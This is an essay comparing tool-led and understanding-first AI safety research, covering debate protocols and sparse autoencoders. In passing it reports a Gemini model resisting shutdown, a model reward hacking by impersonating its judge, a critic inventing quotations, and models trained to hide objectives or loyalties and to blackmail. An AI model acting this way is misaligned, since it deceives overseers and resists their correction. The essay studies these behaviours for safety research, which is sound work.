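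People who put understanding first agree with tool-led researchers that a project doesn't need to show its use in advance, but they disagree about what counts as a result. A tool-led researcher could be satisfied with a probe that reliably detects deception without knowing why it works, but Gao would want to know why before trusting it on a new kind of system. Google DeepMind's team would accept the probe if it beat simpler methods on a good proxy task, and would drop it otherwise. The team would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by whether it helps people do something they couldn't do without it.

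A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that this standard displaces understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with less demanding methods that treat the model as a black box. The projects that survive are those that beat these methods, whether or not they taught anyone how models work. The critique therefore urges researchers to commit either to understanding or to improving a measured result. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another reply from December 2025, is more conciliatory and holds that each camp is right about something important and misses something else.

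The shutdown study is a good example of what the critique describes. The team relied on reading Gemini's reasoning because it took little effort and worked, and nobody learned anything about the model's internals. The team didn't need to, because it wanted to know why Gemini resisted shutdown and the reasoning was enough to explain that. But if future models stopped writing down their reasoning in a form people can read, researchers would need to understand the internals and would have had little reason to practise.

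## Do tool-led results lead to better versions of the problem?

Tool-led researchers also claim that when a method fails, the failure helps them state the problem better. The best-documented test of this claim is debate between AI systems. Debate began with ideas from complexity theory and ran into trouble when people tried it. Theorists have since repaired it twice.

### A game for a limited judge

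People already train AI systems partly by rating their answers, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to get past that limit. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

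In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument about Alaska and Bali, but at each turn a debater has picked the strongest point available. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

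Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to ask how far such a game could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. They replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, the program can answer the class of questions called P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the program only has to check it, the program can handle NP, the class of questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. Letting a second system object takes the program one level higher, and so does each further reply. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, the program can judge any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is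 who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can settle a large question with little work. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, and the rules make her split her total between the numbers below 50 and the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. Bob picks out a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and within seven rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. If Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime, the judge can check that it is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. A debate about the primes below a billion billion would need only about 60 rounds.

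Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. Their theorem covers perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is a program, so it doesn't apply directly to people.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each claimed a different digit, one of them correctly. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels.

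| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change its claim | Honest debater wins, liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one false answer mattered a great deal, as the theory suggests it should, because the honest debater then has fewer arguments to defeat. The experiment is weaker evidence about more capable AI systems because, as *AI safety via debate* acknowledges, it uses a debater who sees more than the judge in place of one who thinks better.

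### A flaw that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which of Alice's figures is wrong. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always work this out, but a real debater may not be able to.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and made ambiguous statements, then later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team found remedies for these tricks. For ambiguity, they proposed cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its AI opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy hasn't seen the debate since then, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

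They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is far beyond any known method. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the honest debater picks one, the dishonest debater divides that range in the same way. Almost every step the judge could check is true, so the chance of landing on a false one is negligible.

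The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also has a mistake they can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says that some unidentified step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that checking a proof is easier. Their practical examples were physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They described a general method for a dishonest debater defending a false answer. The debater repeatedly picks a related claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. After twenty such claims, about ten will be false, which is enough to support a false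 conclusion, and the debater may not know which ten.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. The new finding was that people could regularly produce such situations in ordinary language, and that the results looked much like honest arguments. Complexity theory then helped to state what had gone wrong. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust debate only on conclusions the debater has the resources to verify, rather than on everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions lie outside that range, because experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson.

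### Writing the whole argument out

The failure gave theorists the more exact question of whether they could design a game that an honest debater with limited computing power wins against any liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) answered yes, under certain conditions, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also changed how the theory represents human judgement. In 2018 it was a program that anyone could inspect, but they treated it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. This brought the theory closer to the situation in which Aaronson had been unable to use IP = PSPACE. They point out that the theorem can be false when the computation includes calls to a black box. Having two debaters compete gets around this obstacle.

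The simplest version of their game uses cross-examination, the remedy that had come out of the trials with people. Alice writes out her complete reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the full argument takes T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

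Real people disagree, so a second theorem allows the oracle to give random answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She must say how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the organizers ask a group of raters, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

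This theorem needs a further assumption about how errors build up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if every human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The judge then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with K². With K equal to 1, the figures in the published protocol come to about 20 million samples of a single judgement. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, since proofs like this one seldom aim for small constants.

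The main drawback is that Alice must write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach a conclusion by a fairly short route of its own, while the version people can follow is too long for anyone to produce. Debaters in the original game could avoid writing out the whole argument by exploring only the disputed part. Writing everything out defeats obfuscation by giving up that advantage.

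### Putting probabilities on the pieces

To get the advantage back, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If she is right, she earns a reward that increases with the size of his error.

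In the example of the number with unknown factors, suppose Alice divides the possible range for the smaller factor into ten equally likely parts and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows that one does but not which, so he gives each part a 10% chance. For simplicity, assume the judge can then find out whether the part Alice picks contains the factor. If she says that Bob's 10% is too high, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob lost the original game because he couldn't find the flaw, but in this one Alice can't gain from an argument unless she knows something about it that Bob doesn't.

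This makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can express a little doubt about each of her claims. These doubts may defeat her argument unless its conclusion can survive a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the property she needs stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In their example, two thirds of studies support a drug. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

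Their main theorem has two halves, which need different assumptions:

- **An honest Alice can win.** She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and she must have a stable way to break up the problem. Her expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate.
- **A dishonest Alice can't gain much on average.** This holds even if her argument is unstable and neither side can settle its parts, provided that Bob can do enough extra computation.

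If the assumptions fail, the game tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. A further theorem, about training, supposes that Alice chooses her strategy knowing that Bob will respond to it as well as he can. At every such equilibrium, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if stability and her ability to answer the smaller claims each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels therefore requires that each assumption fail on no more than two or three questions in a million.

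Bob also needs a lot of computation. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of pieces Alice divides each claim into. For ten pieces, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

The theorem in the first version was wrong. It defined stability by how likely each claim is given the others, and the proof failed. Three researchers found the mistake and fixed it by using the separate probability of each claim, and they are now coauthors on the July 2026 revision. Tool-led researchers value this kind of correction, which a plan in ordinary language would probably not have received.

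### Debates with people and current models

None of these theorems shows that people judge debates well or that training produces honest debaters. Most experiments on these points use simpler games than the ones in the theorems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly distinguishes its game from the theoretical versions.

Elasky and colleagues asked weaker models to judge whether stronger ones had solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In some runs, a critic that was free to agree or disagree also commented on the answer. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped where it was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it.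 Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, which fits poorly with the original theory, in which most of the extra power comes from those rounds. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

The most encouraging result comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. When they trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge's verdicts continued to track whether solutions were correct,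 and accuracy no longer fell after its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its arguments. In early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards longer text. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In runs with an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing. A second round from Alice helped with this judge, though it had made no difference with the stronger one.

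Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions, chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The debates covered topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, left accuracy at about 50%. Debate evidently corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still far from reliable. In a group of about 90 people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

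Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for ways to mislead people. They wrote AI debates about detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which a trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have less effect, but a system trained against human judges could search for more effective ones. Speaking order mattered more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

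### Better versions of which problem?

Debate is good evidence that a familiar tool can help researchers find out where they are wrong. In 2018 its proponents hoped that truth would have an advantage in an argument. The theorem showed that this depended on debaters having unlimited computing power, and the trials with people showed how badly debate could go without it. Later theorists therefore knew which assumption to replace. Someone who had started from a general worry about superhuman persuasion might have suspected a similar weakness, but would have found it harder to tell when a remedy had worked.

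Complexity theory deserves only part of the credit, and it was most useful when the problem came from outside it. Theorists had known about the weakness for years before the trials made it urgent, and cross-examination was added because people were being evasive.

The case against begins with the theorems, which still treat human judgement as the standard of truth. In the caffeine example, suppose that three quarters of raters would wrongly call a sound study flawed. The debater who predicts 75% then beats one who insists that the study is sound. Allowing the oracle to be random covers disagreement between people, but not an error that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed wrong human answers as an open problem in 2023, and the later paper again listed systematic human error as one, although by then they had made the game much better at dealing with obfuscation. The judge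 in Kenton and colleagues' experiment preferred long answers, and Liu and colleagues' human judges could be swayed by style. Improving how Bob assigns probabilities would not fix either bias.

The other large omission is training, since a theorem about equilibria helps only if training gets close to one. In 2026, researchers who used reinforcement learning to train language models to play prover-estimator debate reported that the theory's assumptions about how well the players respond to each other systematically failed. According to Elasky and colleagues, the safety case others have sketched for debate also has to assume that training converges.

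Even how well prover-estimator debate handles obfuscation is disputed. One researcher who admired the technical work said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Someone replied that obfuscation used to let liars win, but under this protocol it only stops some honest arguments from winning. Both can be right, and the value of the improvement depends on which honest arguments the protocol rejects.

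Some of them could matter most for safety. Consider the claim that none of the 1,024 functions in a program hides a backdoor. One bad function makes it false. If Alice keeps dividing the program in half, ρ is 2 at each of ten levels, and getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, which is about as much work as checking every function. Alice needs only one stable argument, and she might find a better one, perhaps from overlapping tests that would each expose a backdoor. But nobody has shown that claims such as "this system has no hidden goal" usually have stable arguments.

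A new version of a problem moves closer to the original when it removes an assumption that is false of real people or AI systems, and when experiments with them could refute the assumptions it still makes. It drifts from the original when researchers choose the change mainly because it allows another theorem, or when it narrows the problem and nobody checks whether it still covers the important cases. By this test, the history of research on debate is mixed.

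| Change | What prompted it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | Ambiguous answers in debates between people | Towards the original |
| Honest debaters with limited computing power | Arguments that real debaters couldn't refute | Towards the original, but only for arguments short enough to write out |
| Probabilities and stability | The same failure, and the cost of writing everything out | Undecided until someone shows which real arguments are stable |
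| New definition of stability | A mistake in a proof | A necessary repair that leaves the distance to the original unchanged |
| Juries of varied judges | Errors that judges share | Towards the original, if varied judges make different errors |

The last row shows that theorists sometimes consider what their model omits. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and suggested varied juries as a remedy. Carro and colleagues then tested juries and found that combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels made up of copies of one AI model did badly when they discussed a case. In those panels, a judge who alone had the right answer switched more often than a judge who alone had the wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

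The undecided row needs a similar test. Researchers could return to the physics questions that defeated the human debaters in 2020, train AI systems on them under prover-estimator rules, and reward some provers for defending false answers. If obfuscated arguments stopped winning while honest ones still won, the theory would have solved a problem that came from outside it. Researchers could also sample real safety questions and measure how many have arguments stable enough to use. A low number would count against the protocol but would still improve the question, because theorists would learn which arguments the next version has to handle.

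A result that again reduces how many times a protocol must consult a perfect judge would be a weaker sign of progress. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. That could matter a great deal in practice if debate fails because of problems with training two opponents against each other. If it fails because of the judge's shared mistakes, a single prover could exploit them just as two debaters can. Wentworth's Bob could have checked his feeling of progress on debate by asking which of these failures his latest result would make less likely.

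## Do a tool's own measurements track the original goal?

The trials with human debaters were useful because they tested debate outside complexity theory. Many tools also come with their own measurements, which researchers can collect much faster than results from human trials. Interpretability researchers relied on such measurements while developing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few concepts from a very long list. SAEs improved steadily on these measurements, but when researchers tried them on other tasks, simpler methods usually did as well or better.

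### Rewriting an activation

A language model's activation at a single token is often a list of several thousand numbers. People can't read concepts off these numbers because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers who use SAEs assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that only a few concepts are present at once.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list, with one number for each candidate concept, or latent, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's number and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give the training objective for a common design, which is to make this quantity as small as possible:

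loss = (squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction) + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4.5), and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents together can rebuild the activation exactly. The third alone comes close with 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), which leaves a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

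| Description of (3, 4.5) | Squared error | Active latents | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second latents | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Third latent alone | 0.09 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

With the larger penalty, the shorter description has the lower loss even though it is slightly wrong. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to lower the loss over a huge number of activations, without human labels. Researchers then usually have another language model describe the texts that activate each latent most, and use that description as the latent's label.

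The loss doesn't depend on whether a latent means anything to people, or on which part of the activation the reconstruction misses. In the example, the error is only 0.3% of the activation's squared length. But suppose a monitor checks for harmful intent along the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the third latent. The original activation measures 0.3 in that direction and the reconstruction measures zero, so the reconstruction has lost everything the monitor uses.

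### A number that kept improving

Interest in SAEs grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team began working on them because they might offer a readable version of any activation, which would make many other tasks in the field easier. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

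SAEs also suited the way machine learning researchers like to work. Researchers could try a new design, plot its reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and see whether the error was lower than for earlier designs at the same sparsity. They couldn't check whether an SAE had found the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody knows what those concepts are. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024.

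This was real feedback, since a bad new design would produce a worse curve. But Google DeepMind concluded in December 2025 that, in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, it had learned little either way about its original question. It had found that SAEs still worked on very large models and that some designs reduced the error. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team didn't know what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

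### Harmful requests in new settings

The team eventually looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs detected harmful requests from users.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to do so.

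The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. Other prompts added an instruction that made a harmful-looking request innocuous, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were not in the training data.

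The ordinary probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even in the new settings. No single latent sorted even the training prompts well. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on the training prompts and on fresh prompts of the same kinds, but clearly worse in the new settings. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

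The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on fresh prompts of familiar kinds and by 0.048 in the new settings. The SAE had evidently lost some information about harmful intent, as in the two-number example, and the loss was hard to notice on familiar kinds of prompts.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the probes, so the ordinary probe benefited too. The team might have found the problem without SAEs, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data with simple probes.

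The reason the SAE probes lost is less clear. The SAE may have missed the concepts the model uses, or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. The team later doubted that even a perfect SAE should beat an ordinary probe at this task. Smith and colleagues admit that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail." One failure could just mean they had picked the wrong task, so they gave more weight to other groups' similar results on other tasks.

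### More tasks and better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They checked whether adding SAE probes would improve the final results of a practitioner who already has five standard kinds of probe and picks whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without them. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with a standard probe, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

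A sensible label for a latent can still mislead. One latent responded to the phrase "living room" and scored 0.99 at detecting it in English, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The label was accurate for English text, but the latent tracked the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from every token in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

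They also compared all eight SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The evidence doesn't rule out a small benefit from the newer designs, but more than a year of visible progress on the loss had produced little progress on this task.

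*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE latents. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and then steer a model to include it in its answers. A language model judged the steered answers on fluency, relevance and use of the concept. The simplest internal method was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

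| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the failure at detection came from choosing the latent by its label. When researchers used labelled examples to choose it instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is respectable, but counting words did almost as well, so the detection test was probably quite easy. Choosing the latent this way didn't improve steering.

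In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this was still unfair to SAEs. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. Steering with these latents was still worse than prompting, but for several forums it did about as well as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

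Jørgensen and Hansen's result makes it hard to argue that SAEs can't steer models, but it doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning. They kept only the best matches between latents and tags, and they took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, probably because simple tags are easier to follow than the old labels. And their method needs labelled data, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't.

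### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning looked like a natural use for SAEs. If some latents represent knowledge about biological weapons, researchers might be able to suppress those latents and leave everything else alone.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder's latents to try to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, and tested the result with multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, it used only questions that the model originally got right in all 24 orders of the four answers. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no effect. Setting it to a negative value whenever it was active made the model choose wrong answers. But suppressing enough latents to remove several topics had side effects at least as large as those of RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model.

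The following year, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) added a condition. Its method intervenes on a prompt only if the share of tokens that activate the chosen latents is higher than in 95% of ordinary text.

| Method | Hazardous questions still answered correctly | Unrelated questions still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, suppressing latents wherever they are active | 59.22% | 99.03% |
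| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| SAE, intervening only on flagged prompts | 29.64% | 99.34% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the conditional method removed nearly all the measurable knowledge. Both teams could use SAEs from the same public collection, so the improvement came mainly from a better way of using the tool. Measuring reconstruction error could not have shown that this improvement was possible, and it had not shown the earlier problems either.

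The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so these results don't show whether the model could still answer harmless questions about biology. The main comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, in which an ordinary probe flags the hazardous prompts and the model then declines to answer them. Farrell and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing latents changes the model's output but leaves the knowledge in its weights.

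### Finding what nobody had thought to look for

In most of these tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find and had labelled examples of it, and ordinary probes work best under those conditions. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

According to Google DeepMind, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using SAEs to study why models make up facts when they stumbled on latents that seemed to track whether a model had any information about the person or thing in a prompt. To test this idea, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories.

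They then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing the model's activations along the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer almost every time. The same push could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player, while pushing along the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger model. Anyone can check whether a model declines to answer without knowing what an SAE is, so this is good evidence that the latents had revealed something real. Researchers could have studied the idea with ordinary probes once they had it, but the idea came from the SAE.

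A game that Anthropic ran in 2025 tested discovery more directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases and trained it to hide what it was doing. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned the general objective and not just the 47 biases it was rewarded for exploiting.

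Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The fastest team used an SAE to find latents that were highly active on the incriminating documents.

The training data probably made the game easier than a real audit. A small part of it openly described the biases, so a team could win by finding a few suspicious documents. Google DeepMind points out that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. Marks and colleagues agree that the winning team could have used a simpler search tool instead of the SAE. In a follow-up study, they found other ways of using SAEs that beat the simpler tool, but by then they knew the answer. The game had only four teams, which varied in size and experience, so it can't show which method is best.

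In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with AI agents as the auditors. They built 56 models whose hidden behaviours fell into 14 kinds, such as secret loyalties, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an auditing agent 13 sets of tools in turn and ran each version 16 times on every model. None of the tools searched the training data, so the agent couldn't use the shortcut from the earlier game.

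Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to over 50%. SAEs gave only limited help. But in one group of the models that quietly argued against regulating AI, the agent never noticed the behaviour through conversation alone. When it received a list of the SAE latents most active on 50 ordinary prompts, it saw several about AI governance and regulation, guessed the behaviour and confirmed it with further questions.

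Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool by whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this measure but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, followed false leads or failed to recognize the evidence. For example, an SAE can include the right latent in a long list without anyone noticing it.

There is therefore some evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, although it consists mostly of individual successes. Google DeepMind similarly considers SAEs powerful for finding unexpected things, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere because it no longer thought SAEs justified so much of the field's time.

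### Tests from inside and outside the tool

Reconstruction error is internal feedback, which shows whether one SAE is better than another at what SAEs are trained to do. In the break-even calculation, a lower error raised the chance of solving the simplified problem but gave researchers no information about the chance that the solution would carry over to the original problem. To learn about that, they needed external feedback from a task that makes sense to someone who has never heard of the tool.

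A test can involve a model's behaviour and still depend on the tool's own labels. Google DeepMind contrasts two claims about a model that recognizes tests. The first is that a latent affects the model's behaviour and has a label suggesting it represents awareness of being tested. The second is that steering the model with a direction made from test-related prompts makes it blackmail people more often. The first claim depends on trusting the label, but anyone can check the second by reading the model's output.

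An external test also needs a simple baseline. A score of 0.917 at detecting concepts is less impressive when counting words scores 0.914. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they worked hard on the alternative, even though they had wanted SAEs to do better. In the unlearning studies, by contrast, the first attempt to use the SAE was weak. Researchers therefore have to put similar effort into both sides of the comparison.

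The test must also match what people claim for the tool. Detecting harmful requests was a fair test of whether SAE probes would work better in new settings, but a poor test of whether SAEs help people notice things they weren't looking for. A team that ran only that test might have abandoned SAEs for the wrong reason.

### Was the tool at fault, or the measure?

Defenders of tool-led research can point out that researchers found the error and acted on it, and that people who knew the tool well did much of the work. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had each helped develop at least two of the eight SAE designs, and both coauthored the study on harmful requests and the one with 113 datasets. Their experience made the negative results more convincing, because it was harder to argue that the researchers had used SAEs badly. The tests also led to better questions, such as why a latent fails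 in French and what information a reconstruction loses.

On this view, researchers' mistake was relying on reconstruction error for so long. They could have trained a few probes on SAE latents in early 2024 and still been doing tool-led research.

But starting from a tool made that mistake more likely. An SAE comes with a loss, and improving the loss is the obvious next step. A researcher who had started from the problem of harmful requests would probably have tried an ordinary probe almost immediately and found it nearly perfect. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, even though linear probes are much older and simpler than the SAEs they had been working on. The correction was also slow. A year passed between Anthropic's paper and the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, and in February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues still knew of only two studies that had found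 SAEs unhelpful on an outside task.

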